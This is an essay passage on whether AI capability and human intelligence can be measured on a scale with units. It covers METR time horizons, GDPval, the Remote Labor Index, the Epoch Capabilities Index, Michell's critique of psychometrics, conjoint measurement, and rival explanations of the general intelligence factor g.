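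METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. It published the results in November 2026 in a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but that models do worse on tasks that require judgement. For instance, when METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful. Tasks like this are closer to a researcher's real work, but people have to grade them, and their grades are less repeatable than a computer's.

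### Scoring models on paid work

Another way to choose the tasks is to use work that people get paid for. This is close to the productivity measure from economics suggested in reply to Yudkowsky, although the best-known tests count finished tasks rather than money earned.

OpenAI's GDPval tests models on tasks from 44 occupations. People who work in each occupation compare a model's output with a human professional's without knowing which is which, and the score is the share of tasks on which the model wins or ties. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* reports OpenAI's figures, which rise from 38.8% for GPT-5 to 70.9% for GPT-5.2. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and GPT-5.2 in December, although The Decoder describes the jump as happening within a month.

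OpenAI called GPT-5.2 the first model to perform at or above the level of human experts on such tasks. The score counts ties as wins, so two equally good competitors would each score above 50%. If judges declared a tie in 20% of cases, each would win 40% and score 60%. A result of 70.9% is above that, but by less than it is above 50%. OpenAI also limits its claim to "well-specified knowledge work tasks", as quoted in *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5* (Buntz, 2025). Such tasks leave out working out what a client wants, which is often a large part of the job.

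OpenAI internally uses a second version of GDPval, with longer workflows from real projects in fields such as consulting, finance and design. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on this version than GPT-6 Astra. Points on the two versions aren't interchangeable, so we can't add this gain to the earlier ones.

The Remote Labor Index, from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, tests machines on complete projects that freelancers had done for pay, in areas such as design, architecture and video. Its score is the share of projects on which evaluators judge that a reasonable client would find the machine's work at least as good as the freelancer's. The best system at its launch in October 2025 scored 2.5%. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* now reports 41.3% for the model it is named after, about twice the 21.3% of the next best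 in its table.

In late 2025, the best models matched or beat professionals on most tasks in GDPval and on almost none in the Remote Labor Index. Both tests compared AI with professionals on paid work, but the Remote Labor Index used larger freelance projects, many of which required pictures, sound or 3D models as well as text. A figure for "the share of paid work that AI can do" therefore means little without a description of the jobs.

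OpenAI has also applied the idea of task length to its own researchers' work. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October, OpenAI's agents succeeded without help on 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 23% and 13% in March. The October results suggest a 50% time horizon of no more than a few hours, although METR had credited Opus 4.6 with 12 hours in February. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites data of this kind as evidence that extrapolations from METR's chart greatly overstate what AI can do in real research.

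The gap shows that a time horizon depends on both the model and the set of tasks. It doesn't show that METR made a mistake, because the tasks are different and OpenAI estimated their lengths. In OpenAI's data, the kind of work seems to matter more than its length. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of tasks that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models, a difference of 54 percentage points. The difference between the two ranges of task length was 11 points.

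Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two at the top of its index. An ECI value places a model relative to other models and to the benchmarks, and no point on the scale marks where a model would meet that standard.

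## The view that intelligence can be ranked but has no units

People who use IQ, the ECI or time horizons often treat the differences between the numbers as amounts of something. Binet did not think his own scale allowed this. He and Simon wrote that it didn't measure intelligence, because we can't lay intellectual qualities on top of one another as we can lengths. They called it a classification, "a hierarchy among diverse intelligences", and thought that for practical purposes this was as good as a measure. Lewis Terman, the psychologist who adapted the test for American use, underlined that phrase and wrote "meaning?" in response.

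Michell thinks Binet meant that the steps in the hierarchy differ in kind. The French mathematician Jules Tannery had already raised this objection to measuring sensations. As a sensation of heat intensifies, it starts to hurt, so the later steps don't just add more of what the earlier steps added. Michell suggests that prison security may be similar. One prison might be more secure than another because its walls are higher, and a third more secure still because it searches visitors. We can rank the three, but a wall and a search are not two amounts of the same thing. Binet's tasks raise the same doubt. One is to tell chocolate from wood, and another is to work out the time on a clock with its hands swapped. It is hard to say what we would have to add to the first ability to get the second.

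This doesn't prove that intelligence has no units. Michell points out that ice, water and steam also differ in kind, yet their temperatures differ only in amount. Abilities that look very different could likewise depend on different amounts of one thing. His main complaint is that psychologists assumed they do without ever checking.

### What a quantity has that an order lacks

The German mathematician Otto Hölder worked out in 1901 what it takes for something to be a quantity. Michell (2008), in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, compares his conditions with those for an order. An order only requires that of any two different levels one is greater, that the other is not also greater, and that if a is greater than b and b than c, then a is greater than c. A continuous quantity such as length must also meet these conditions:

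- If two levels differ, the greater one is made up of the smaller one plus a third.
- Any two levels add up to another level, which is greater than either.
- The result of adding levels doesn't depend on their order or on how we group them.
- There is no smallest level, and there are no gaps.

Joining two rods end to end shows that lengths add. We can't combine two people's intelligence this way, but the same is true of temperature, since mixing two buckets of water at 30 degrees doesn't give water at 60. The evidence that an attribute is a quantity is sometimes indirect, but Michell insists that there has to be some.

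Michell (2000), in *Normal Science, Pathological Science and Psychometrics*, accuses psychometricians of taking it for granted that mental abilities are quantities and of hiding the fact that they had never tested this. He doesn't object to untested assumptions, which are common in science, as long as scientists acknowledge them. He blames the concealment partly on Stevens, who defined measurement as assigning numerals to things according to rules. By that definition, anyone who scores a test has measured something. The statistician Shalizi, in *Measurement in Psychology*, a review of Michell's book of that name, remarks that social security numbers would then be measurements of people. Michell also thinks psychologists had motives to avoid examining the assumption, since presenting their young discipline as quantitative brought it prestige and calling tests measuring instruments made them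 easier to promote.

Uher (2025) goes further in *Statistics is not measurement*. She points out that statistical methods treat the numbers 1, 2 and 3 the same way whether they stand for shoe sizes or hand gestures, so no analysis of scores can establish what the scores represent. In her view, psychometrics produces numbers that are useful for prediction but don't justify conclusions about the mind.

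### A test that needs only comparisons

Until 1964, psychologists could reply that nobody knew how to test whether something was a quantity if it couldn't be added up directly. That year, R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey published the theory of conjoint measurement. They proved that when a result depends on two things, we can sometimes tell that both are quantities just by comparing results.

Michell illustrates this with ability and motivation, but it also works with people and test items. Suppose these are three people's chances of answering three items correctly:

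| | Hard item | Medium item | Easy item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 12% | 27% | 50% |
| Ben | 27% | 50% | 73% |
| Cara | 50% | 73% | 88% |

Ann does as well on the medium item as Ben does on the hard one, so the drop in difficulty from hard to medium makes up for the gap in their abilities. Ben does as well on the easy item as Cara does on the medium one, so the drop from medium to easy makes up for the gap between Ben and Cara. If ability and difficulty are quantities whose effects add up, the drop from hard to easy must make up for the gap between Ann and Cara. Ann should therefore do as well on the easy item as Cara does on the hard one, and she does.

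This condition is called double cancellation because Ben and the medium item both drop out of the final comparison. Now suppose Ann had a 40% chance on the easy item and Cara a 60% chance on the hard one. The three people would still rank in the same order on every item, and the items would rank in the same order for every person. But the prediction would fail. We could rank the abilities and difficulties, but we could not assign them quantities that add up to produce the table.

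The test doesn't assume a particular link function, because any curve that rises with the gap between ability and difficulty gives the same comparisons. Michell adds that only some comparisons are informative. Cara must do better on the easy item than Ann does on the hard one if there is any order at all, so that result can't show that ability is a quantity. To find evidence of a quantity, we have to compare an abler person on a harder item with a less able person on an easier one, as the last step did.

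In practice the test is hard to carry out. Nobody can observe a person's chance of answering an item correctly, because people who see it twice remember it. This should be easier with language models, since a researcher can ask one the same question a thousand times and clear its memory each time. Larger tables also have to pass more conditions of this kind, and more complicated ones. Michell wrote in 2008 that the first two, double and triple cancellation, were the only ones psychologists had worked out how to use to tell a quantity from an order.

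### Do item response models already test it?

In *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004) agreed that Michell's charge applies to researchers who add up right answers and declare the total a measurement, but replied that it does not apply to all of psychometrics. Item response models make predictions that can turn out wrong, and researchers routinely test those predictions and often reject the model.

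Borsboom and Mellenbergh also point out that Rasch's model, which Michell had criticised, is very close to the conjoint measurement he recommends. They see it as a form of conjoint measurement that can handle error, which the original theory can't. In Rasch's model, the chance of success depends only on ability minus difficulty, so its predictions always satisfy double cancellation. The table above uses Rasch's formula, with abilities of 0, 1 and 2 and difficulties of 2, 1 and 0.

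Borsboom and Mellenbergh concede that checking a model's fit does not test the assumption of quantity by itself. A model may fit badly because the ability is not a quantity, but also because the items are biased, the curve has the wrong shape, or success depends on two abilities. This is an example of the Quine–Duhem thesis, which holds that scientists can only test a hypothesis together with others. Borsboom and Mellenbergh argue that if this problem makes psychometrics pathological, it makes all science pathological too.

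They also don't accept that every real quantity has to pass the double cancellation test. A question might tempt very intelligent people to look for a more complicated answer than the tester had in mind. They could then find it harder than a second question, while everyone else found it easier than the second. Double cancellation might then fail, even if intelligence were as real a quantity as length.

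Michell's answer, *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error* (2004), examines six textbooks. When a model doesn't fit the data, the textbooks suggest several things that might be wrong with the model, but never that the ability might not be a quantity. Michell also considers a good fit weak evidence, because researchers drop the items that spoil it. Models can also fit when there is no reason to suppose a quantity. Michell once built a set of attitude statements based only on an order, and people's responses fitted an item response model almost perfectly. Other researchers found that Rasch's model fitted items based on Jean Piaget's stages of child development, which his theory only puts in order.

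Borsboom and Mellenbergh seem right that no single test could establish whether intelligence has units, and that failing double cancellation wouldn't rule units out. But Michell can accept both points and still argue that a good fit is weak evidence of equal steps, because an attribute that can only be ranked can also produce a good fit. Even data that passed every cancellation test would give no basis for choosing between the two versions of Rasch's formula, in which different steps count as equal.

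### Better questions would give less information

Michell's most striking argument is that the distances on Rasch's scale come entirely from error. In Rasch's model, people sometimes fail items below their level and pass items above it, and the distances depend on how gradually their success falls off as items get harder. If testers could remove everything that causes these slips, each person would pass every item up to some difficulty and fail all the harder ones, a pattern the sociologist Louis Guttman described in 1944. If Ann then passed the three easiest items, Ben the four easiest and Cara the five easiest, the results would show their order but not whether the fourth item was barely harder than the third or enormously harder.

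So a perfect test would give only an order, while an imperfect one appears to give distances as well. Michell compares this to seeing planets around a star through a haze and finding none once the haze clears. An astronomer would conclude that the haze had created the appearance of planets.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (Lewis, 2026), an essay mostly about AI, suggests a possible reply. A strict pass or fail carries less information than a probability of success, so the test with no slips may not be the better measurement. This reply works if the slips are part of the ability. For example, a chess player who sometimes blunders against weaker opponents is less reliable. The reply doesn't work if the slips come from tiredness or unclear wording.

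In another of Lewis's examples, Alice is 10% more productive than Bob, and both apply for the same jobs. An employer who can detect differences of 1% will nearly always choose Alice, while one who can detect only differences of 50% will choose her only slightly more often than Bob. On a scale based on who gets the job, Alice is therefore far ahead of Bob with the first employer and slightly ahead with the second, although she is 10% more productive in both cases. The error here comes from the employer's judgment, so the size of a gap on such a scale depends on how precise the test is as well as on the people who take it.

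### The link function sets the steps in the ECI

To say that AI is speeding up or slowing down, we need a scale on which equal steps represent equal gains in capability. Lewis argues that no such scale exists. His first reason in the case of the ECI is that the distances on its scale come from the link function, the curve that converts a gap in capability into an expected score.

Take three models that score 50%, 73% and 95% on one benchmark. The second column below places them with the S-shaped logistic curve that Epoch uses, and the third with a straight line:

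| Score | Position by logistic curve | Position by straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 73% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 95% | 2.9 | 2.0 |

The second step is nearly twice as large as the first if we use the curve, but about the same size if we use the line. Ho and colleagues tried both on their collection of benchmark scores, and as Lewis notes, the two fitted almost equally well, accounting for 86.4% and 86.8% of the variation. Scores near 0% or 100% could in principle decide between link functions, but on benchmarks these scores are too noisy to help much. Lopsided matches did help in chess, where the people who maintain the ratings changed their link function because weak players were beating strong ones more often than the old curve predicted.

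Lewis considers this a fairly small problem, because changing the curve would alter individual gaps but leave the broad trend much the same. He is more worried by the assumption that the curve has the same shape for every benchmark, apart from being shifted or stretched. If each benchmark can have a curve of its own, the data only determine an order. (The Dutch researcher Robert Mokken developed models of this looser kind in 1971.)

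The assumption matters because people keep designing new benchmarks to separate the latest models. If AI progress is slowing, but each new benchmark is only slightly harder than the last and more sensitive to small differences, large gains in score could make the slowdown look like steady progress. Epoch's method can correct for sensitivity by estimating a slope for each benchmark, but only if all the curves share the assumed shape.

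Researchers could perhaps select benchmarks with the same slope, so that Rasch's simpler model applied. Lewis thinks this could produce a genuine interval scale, but its unit would be the odds of answering benchmark questions correctly. Chess ratings already use a similar unit. A player rated 100 points above an opponent can expect to win about 64% of the time (counting a draw as half a win), whatever their levels, and we can convert the ratings into strengths so that doubling a player's strength doubles their odds of winning. In chess, the odds of winning are close to what we mean by being good, but even there they can mislead. The best programs never lose to people, so this scale would make them infinitely better. Lewis thinks they never lose more because they avoid clear mistakes than because they play brilliant moves. In mathematics or programming, there is even less reason to think that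 a thousand times the odds of answering correctly means a thousand times the ability.

### The same progress can look steady or explosive

The best models rise in a fairly straight line on a chart of the ECI, but curve upwards ever more steeply on a chart of METR's time horizons. Lewis argues that the two charts show essentially the same thing with different vertical axes.

METR's method treats the logarithm of the time horizon as the model's ability, and ability in such a model closely follows the number of tasks solved. Lewis finds that each additional 6% of METR's tasks corresponds to about one doubling of the time horizon. Here is that rule applied to an invented series of models released half a year apart:

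| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 50% | 56% | 62% | 68% | 74% |
| Time horizon | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 16 hours |

A plot of the first row shows steady progress, but a plot of the second shows that the latest release added eight times as much as the second release did.

Lewis suggests that the explosive shape comes from how long tasks take people. As a task gets harder for someone, the time it takes them grows exponentially. An adult can recall an answer from the times tables much faster than a child can work it out. The same adult might need weeks with textbooks to solve an exam problem that a doctoral student in mathematics could solve far more quickly. METR's staff were about ten times faster than its hired testers at tasks from the maintenance of METR's code, but few people would conclude that the staff were ten times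 as capable. If human ability relates to time in this way, a steadily improving model's time horizon will grow exponentially.

He admits that it could be the other way round. Time may be what really matters, and our intuitions may compress large differences in capability as our ears compress differences in loudness. To show what this would commit us to, he compares two versions of Claude:

| | Time horizon |
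|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 293 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 719 minutes |
| Difference | 426 minutes |

If capability is proportional to the time horizon, then one version update added more capability than all progress in computing up to and including Opus 4.5. If we instead count doublings of the time horizon, the update added about 1.3, far fewer than the roughly 9.2 between GPT-3.5, which had a time horizon of 30 seconds, and Opus 4.5.

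Lewis says his example may be a "cheap shot". Opus 4.6 was somewhat above the trend, METR's estimate for it is very uncertain, and its gain on the 80% time horizon was only about 40% as large as all earlier progress. But the step from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 was also larger than all the progress before it, on both time horizons. Any quantity that keeps doubling gains as much in each doubling as it had gained in all the time before.

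If the world's computing capacity doubles in a year, that year adds as much as all the previous years together, and nobody finds that absurd. The same claim about Opus 4.6 seems absurd because we have a rough sense of what the update could do that its predecessor couldn't. The example is a good reason not to use minutes as a unit of capability, but it can't show that doublings are the right unit.

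### Did AI progress speed up in 2024?

A constant exponential is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so the dispute over whether progress is steady or explosive doesn't affect the finding by Ho and colleagues that progress roughly doubled in speed around April 2024. Epoch then looked for the same change elsewhere and found it in a set of mathematics benchmarks and in the time horizons, but not in the benchmark WeirdML. A plausible cause is that companies began moving at about that time to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer.

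Lewis thinks a change in the tests could explain much of this. The shift to reasoning models coincided with the release of many new benchmarks, most of them on mathematics, programming and multi-step problems, which reasoning models do best. If the tests put more weight on reasoning just as the models get better at it, an index of general capability will rise faster even if general capability is not improving any faster.

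He looked for signs of this in Epoch's data. Benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as older ones, or about twice as steep if he switches off the part of Epoch's method that pulls extreme values towards zero. The mathematics benchmarks include one older test with a lower slope, and their acceleration looks smaller to him than the ECI's. WeirdML, which showed no acceleration, has a low slope.

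Time horizons may not be independent evidence, because METR's tasks also change partway along the scale. The easiest quarter are mostly single steps of a software developer's work, and most of the rest are longer tasks that combine many steps. Longer tasks magnify small differences between models. If a task has 20 steps that must all succeed, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes 12% of such tasks, and one that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 36%. The share of tasks solved began to rise faster at about 25%, which is where the short tasks run out.

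An oddity in METR's results supports the idea that one curve doesn't suit both short and long tasks. Changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes lowers its 50% time horizon by about a quarter, even though a better record should not make a model look worse. This happens because the curve has a single slope. With no failures among the short tasks, the best-fitting curve drops more steeply through the long ones and crosses 50% earlier.

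Lewis describes his case as far from conclusive. His theory predicts steeper slopes, but so do other explanations. The new benchmarks may be more sensitive, in which case Epoch's method may have corrected for this and measured the models' capabilities correctly. Or the old benchmarks may only look less sensitive because most of the models tested are recent and score near the maximum on them. He also chose the cut-off date for convenience, looked up some of the release dates himself, and didn't refit the index to earlier and later benchmarks separately.

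Both explanations could be true, since reasoning models could have sped up real progress while the choice of tests exaggerated the speedup. But if Lewis is right about the time horizons, the same kind of change in the tests affected both them and the ECI, so their agreement is much weaker confirmation than it appears. It then seems reasonable to believe that models improved quickly after 2024, particularly at reasoning, without putting much trust in the claim that general progress became twice as fast.

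### Working with the order alone

One response is to give up on units and make only claims that depend on rank order. This is enough for many purposes. Binet needed to find out which children belonged in special classes, and a company choosing a model mostly needs to know which one is better.

The speed of progress is harder to measure, and counting places in the ranking doesn't help. Lewis imagines that Anthropic has a far better model than any now available. If the company releases only that model, the top of the ranking rises by one place. If it releases a hundred small upgrades on the way to the same model, the ranking rises by a hundred places in the same period, and progress seems to have exploded.

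Dates allow some comparisons of progress even if capability has no units. If one company's models take 12 months to get from the level of GPT-4 to the level of GPT-5 and another's take 18, the first company moved faster over that stretch on any scale that keeps the order. We can also say that one company is nine months behind another. We can compare how long the first company took to get from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but we can't say whether its progress accelerated, because we can't tell from a ranking which gap in capability was larger.

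Lewis thinks our intuitions give us slightly more than a ranking. Iceland is more democratic than the United States, which is more democratic than North Korea, and the second gap is clearly larger. In the same way, we can be confident that the ECI is closer to the truth about capability than the ECI raised to the 250th power. These intuitions rule out absurd scales, but they are far too rough to establish whether progress became 50% or 100% faster.

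### Using money as the unit

If capability has no natural unit, we could measure something that does. Lewis considers economic effects the least bad summary of AI progress. What customers will pay for a better model shows how much the improvement is worth to them, though not how much more capable the model is. Economic effects are also easier to care about, because most people know what it would mean for unemployment to double, while few know what an ECI of 300 would mean.

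Earnings are only loosely related to ability, though. Lewis notes that the best footballers run barely faster than ordinary professionals, but their earnings and trophies can be many times greater. When the winner takes most of the rewards, a slightly better player can earn far more. The same may happen with AI models when most customers choose whichever is currently best.

The economic indicators also conflict. The revenue of AI companies is growing roughly exponentially, but any effect on employment is still hard to detect. Time horizons rose from about one hour to about five during 2025 and 2026. Over the same period, METR's estimate of AI's effect on software engineers went from a 20% slowdown to a 20% speedup, though the later estimate comes with many caveats. Economic effects also appear only after people have learned to use a model and built products around it, so they make a poor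 early warning.

Trends measured in real units, such as dollars, aren't necessarily safe to extend either. One reader of Lewis's essay observed that if Anthropic's revenue keeps growing at its current rate, it will equal the rest of the world's output in about three years.

### Levels that are not ordinary numbers

Shalizi accepts most of Michell's critique but objects that Michell defines measurement too narrowly. Hölder's conditions describe quantities like length, but scientists also use mathematical structures that don't work like length. Rotations in space don't add up as lengths do, because turning an object about two different axes can give different results depending on which turn comes first. Sequencing a genome produces a string of letters, and Shalizi thinks it looks very much like measurement. If psychologists could show that minds had some structure of this kind, the lack of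 units wouldn't matter.

In *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, Alexander proposes a measure whose values are ordinals, numbers that mark positions in a sequence and continue past all the finite ones. He applies it to agents that only list truths they know, like an intelligent machine left alone in an empty room.

Alexander introduces ordinals with computer programs that print other programs. A program that prints nothing stands for 0. Every other program stands for the first ordinal greater than those of all the programs it prints, so a program that prints the first one stands for 1, and a program that prints that one stands for 2. If we notice the pattern, we can write one program that prints the whole series. That program stands for ω, the first ordinal greater than every whole number. A program that prints the program for ω stands for ω + 1, and noticing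 further patterns leads to ω × 2, then to ω², and so on without end. Alexander conjectures that noticing each new pattern takes more intelligence than noticing the one before. An agent's level is the smallest ordinal that is at least as great as all those for which it knows a program.

The intelligence explosion argument assumes that if each machine is more intelligent than its maker, the series eventually passes any level we name, a step Chalmers considered doubtful. This is true if intelligence is an ordinary number and each machine exceeds its maker by at least one unit, but Alexander sees no reason why it should be true of minds. He imagines an immortal designer who builds a series of agents, each much more intelligent than the last, but keeps all of them less intelligent than itself. One advantage of ordinals is that they allow for this, because a series that goes 1, 2, 3 and so on never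 reaches ω.

He also proves that if one agent knows another's complete program and knows that everything the other claims to know is true, then the first has the higher level. The first agent can write a program that prints every program the second recognises as standing for an ordinal, and by definition this new program stands for a greater ordinal than all of them. A designer who knows this much about a machine it has built is therefore more intelligent than the machine, which Alexander presents as evidence against an intelligence explosion. But developers of language models have the complete program without knowing that everything the model claims to know is true, so the proof doesn't rule out their building something more intelligent than they are.

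The measure doesn't apply to a crow or a chess program, because neither lists theorems. It also doesn't supply units, because the result of adding its values depends on their order, which violates Hölder's conditions. Adding a place to the end of an endless queue makes a longer sequence, ω + 1, but adding one at the front gives an endless queue like the original, so 1 + ω equals ω.

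## Whether there is one intelligence to measure or many

Anyone who gives each mind a single value, whether in IQ points or in ordinals, assumes that intelligence is one thing, or at least that its parts rise and fall together closely enough for one value to represent them all. In people, the main evidence for this is the positive manifold, the finding that scores on different mental tests correlate positively. Psychologists largely accept this finding but disagree about its cause.

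Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes two meanings of g. Psychometric g is a statistical summary of how test scores correlate. Psychological g would be something in the mind that causes the correlation. There could be a psychometric g without a psychological one, just as a stock market index summarizes share prices without making any of them rise.

### Four explanations of the positive manifold

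The oldest explanation is that something in the mind helps with every kind of mental task, and some people have more of it than others. Spearman thought of it as mental energy, and *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g* lists mental speed as another candidate. Jensen compared mental abilities to two electric motors that run off the same battery. The motors have no parts in common, but both slow down as the battery runs low.

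In 1914 the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson found that tests can correlate without any common cause. He supposed that the mind has a huge number of small, unrelated abilities, and that each test draws on a different selection of them. Two tests then correlate to the extent that their selections overlap.

The Dutch psychologist Han van der Maas and his colleagues proposed in 2006 that abilities start out unrelated but help each other grow, an idea they called mutualism. A large vocabulary helps a child follow more explanations and so get better at reasoning, and better reasoning helps the child work out what new words mean. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* explains that the researchers adapted equations ecologists use for animal populations, so that each ability grows partly by itself and partly because of the others.

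In a simple version with two abilities, each ends up at the level it would have reached alone plus a fifth of the other's final level. A child who would have reached 10 in both vocabulary and reasoning ends up at 12.5 in both. A second child, with more talent for words, would have reached 16 in vocabulary and 10 in reasoning, and ends up at 18.75 in vocabulary and 13.75 in reasoning. The second child reasons better than the first despite having no more talent for reasoning. If the two talents are unrelated and vary equally across a population, the final abilities correlate at 0.38.

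Process overlap theory, which Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed in 2016, is a more specific version of Thomson's idea. In this theory, some mental processes, such as keeping track of intermediate results or ignoring distractions, are necessary for nearly all difficult tasks. Others are useful only for words, or only for shapes. According to *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory*, strength in one specific process can make up for weakness in another within the same domain, but nothing can make up for a weak general process. Someone who loses track of 40% of hard problems can't solve more than 60% of them, whether they are about words or shapes. Tests of all kinds therefore correlate, although there are several general processes and none of them is g. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* adds that this would explain why g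 is so closely related to working memory.

### A general factor from unrelated abilities

Thomson's result is surprising, so an example helps. Suppose there are 10,000 small abilities, all unrelated and equally important, and a person's score on a test is the sum of their levels in the abilities that test draws on. Four tests draw on random sets of 6,400, 4,900, 3,600 and 2,500 of these abilities.

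The first test uses 64% of all the abilities, so we should expect it to use about 64% of the 4,900 in the second test, or 3,136. When the abilities are unrelated and vary equally, the correlation between two tests is the number they share divided by the square root of the product of the numbers they use. For the first two tests, that is 3,136 / √(6,400 × 4,900) = 0.56. The other pairs work the same way:

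| Tests | Abilities in common | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 3,136 | 0.56 |
| 1 and 3 | 2,304 | 0.48 |
| 1 and 4 | 1,600 | 0.40 |
| 2 and 3 | 1,764 | 0.42 |
| 2 and 4 | 1,225 | 0.35 |
| 3 and 4 | 900 | 0.30 |

These are the same correlations as in the earlier example of Spearman's model, where a single general factor produced them. Factor analysis again yields one factor, with loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, and Spearman's tetrad differences are again zero. Yet only about 280 of the 10,000 abilities contribute to all four tests, and no single ability makes up more than 1/2,500 of any test.

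Shalizi (2007), in *g, a Statistical Myth*, simulated a similar model with 11 tests, as many as in one version of Wechsler's battery, and 2,766 unrelated abilities, only three of which contributed to every test. In the first run, with 1,000 simulated people, one factor accounted for 48% of the variation in scores, and the data passed a standard statistical test for having a single factor. In a thousand repetitions with new random selections, the factor accounted for 29% on average.

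Shalizi doesn't think the mind works this way. He points out that real intelligence tests fail the check for a single factor that his simulated tests passed. He wanted to show that the usual signs of a common cause can appear without one.

### Shalizi's critique and a reply to it

He also argues that once we know all the tests correlate positively, we learn nothing new by finding a general factor in the scores. If all the correlations in a table are positive, a theorem guarantees that one factor accounts for more of the variation than any other and that every test loads positively on it.

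The theorem doesn't determine how large the factor will be. Three tests that all correlate at 0.1 have a general component that accounts for 40% of the variation, only slightly more than the 33% it would account for if they were unrelated. But large factors are also easy to get. When Shalizi filled tables for five imaginary tests with random positive correlations, one factor accounted for 47% of the variation on average, about as much as g does in real batteries. He also analysed ten attributes of cars and found a leading factor that roughly corresponded to size. This factor is a convenient summary of the fact that larger cars tend to be heavier, longer and more powerful, not the cause of a car's length.

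Shalizi also claims that tests correlate because psychologists design them to. Psychologists accept a new test because it correlates with the old ones, and then count that correlation as evidence for g.

The blog post *Is Psychometric g a Myth?*, which defends g, replies that many psychologists tried to do the opposite. The psychologists who made the 1989 Woodcock–Johnson battery thought g was a statistical artefact and set out to measure nine separate abilities. The correlations between its 29 tests were still all positive, though the lowest was only 0.05. When Carroll reanalysed the data, most of the tests depended more on g than on the ability they were designed to measure.

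Jean Piaget's tasks are an even better example, since he wanted to know how children's thinking develops, not to rank the children. In one type of task, children say whether the amount of water changes when it is poured into a differently shaped glass. When 150 children did 27 of his tasks, the scores had a strong general factor, which correlated highly with results on Wechsler's test. The sample included more children with mild intellectual disabilities than an ordinary group would, which makes the correlations look somewhat higher.

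The reply seems right about this. In the study by Johnson and colleagues, all 861 correlations between the 42 tests were positive, including those between tests from different batteries, whose makers had no reason to make them agree. So the positive manifold is a fact about people that needs an explanation. But this doesn't answer Shalizi's main argument that we can't infer the explanation from the correlations alone.

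The post also cites other evidence, including that g is heritable and predicts success at school and work. How well it predicts is a separate question. Shalizi's essay already answers the argument from heritability. It points out that if we add a person's height to the level of fat in their blood, the sum will be heritable because both parts are, but that doesn't make it a meaningful trait.

The post's last argument is that Thomson's model, even if correct, would not refute g. Height is the combined length of many bones, and people still accept it as real. In the example with 10,000 abilities, the sum of a person's abilities correlates with the four tests at 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, exactly as g did. An IQ test in that world would give a fair estimate of a person's general level.

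This also weakens the post's argument that Thomson's theory conflicts with the nearly perfect correlations Johnson and colleagues found between the general factors of different batteries. If every test draws at random on the same pool, each battery's general factor reflects the same total, so the factors should agree just as closely. They would differ, as the post claims Thomson's theory predicts, only if the batteries drew on different parts of the pool.

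Whether g is a cause or a total matters little for ranking people, but it matters a great deal for raising intelligence. If there is a common cause and we can increase it, all abilities should improve. In Thomson's model, improving one small ability barely changes anything. If abilities help each other grow, teaching a child one skill well could eventually improve others.

### Evidence that could separate the explanations

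A common cause and Thomson's model can produce the same correlations, so other evidence has to decide between them. Jensen thought that evidence from brain damage decided against Thomson's model. Some people lose one ability almost completely but keep another that correlates closely with it in the general population. If the two abilities correlated because they used many of the same small parts, damage to those parts should harm both. Jensen compared the abilities to separate motors, one of which can break while the other keeps running. Shalizi instead uses similar evidence to show that the mind has many specialised parts that factor analysis never revealed. Mutualism is also compatible with selective damage, since an ability that once helped another to grow may no longer be necessary for it in adulthood.

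Jensen also found it odd, if Thomson was right, that scores for repeating digits forwards and backwards correlate less with each other than vocabulary scores do with scores for copying patterns in blocks. The two digit tasks seem to have much more in common. A follower of Thomson can reply that vocabulary and block patterns must share more small abilities than they appear to, but without an independent way to count abilities, this reply could explain any result.

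The best way to test mutualism is to follow people over time. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* reports on 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took tests twice, about a year and a half apart. Those with larger vocabularies at the start gained more in reasoning, and those who reasoned better gained more in vocabulary. Mutualism explained these gains better than either a common cause or the theory that people use their reasoning ability to acquire knowledge.

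Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, found the same pattern in 227 children aged six to eight. They also simulated data and found that if one of the other theories were true, a study of this size would almost certainly have favoured it.

This is the most direct evidence for any of the four explanations, but it covers only two abilities and nobody ran an experiment. A good school might raise a child's vocabulary early and improve their reasoning later, which would look like mutualism. A 2013 review of training studies, cited in the reply to Shalizi, found that people who train their working memory improve at what they practise but not at other mental tasks. That is a problem for mutualism, and also for process overlap theory, in which working memory is a bottleneck for almost everything. But a few weeks of practice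 may be too short to compare with years of growing up.

Several of these explanations could be partly true at once. Two abilities could share some processes, benefit from the same healthy brain, and help each other grow.

### Language models as test-takers

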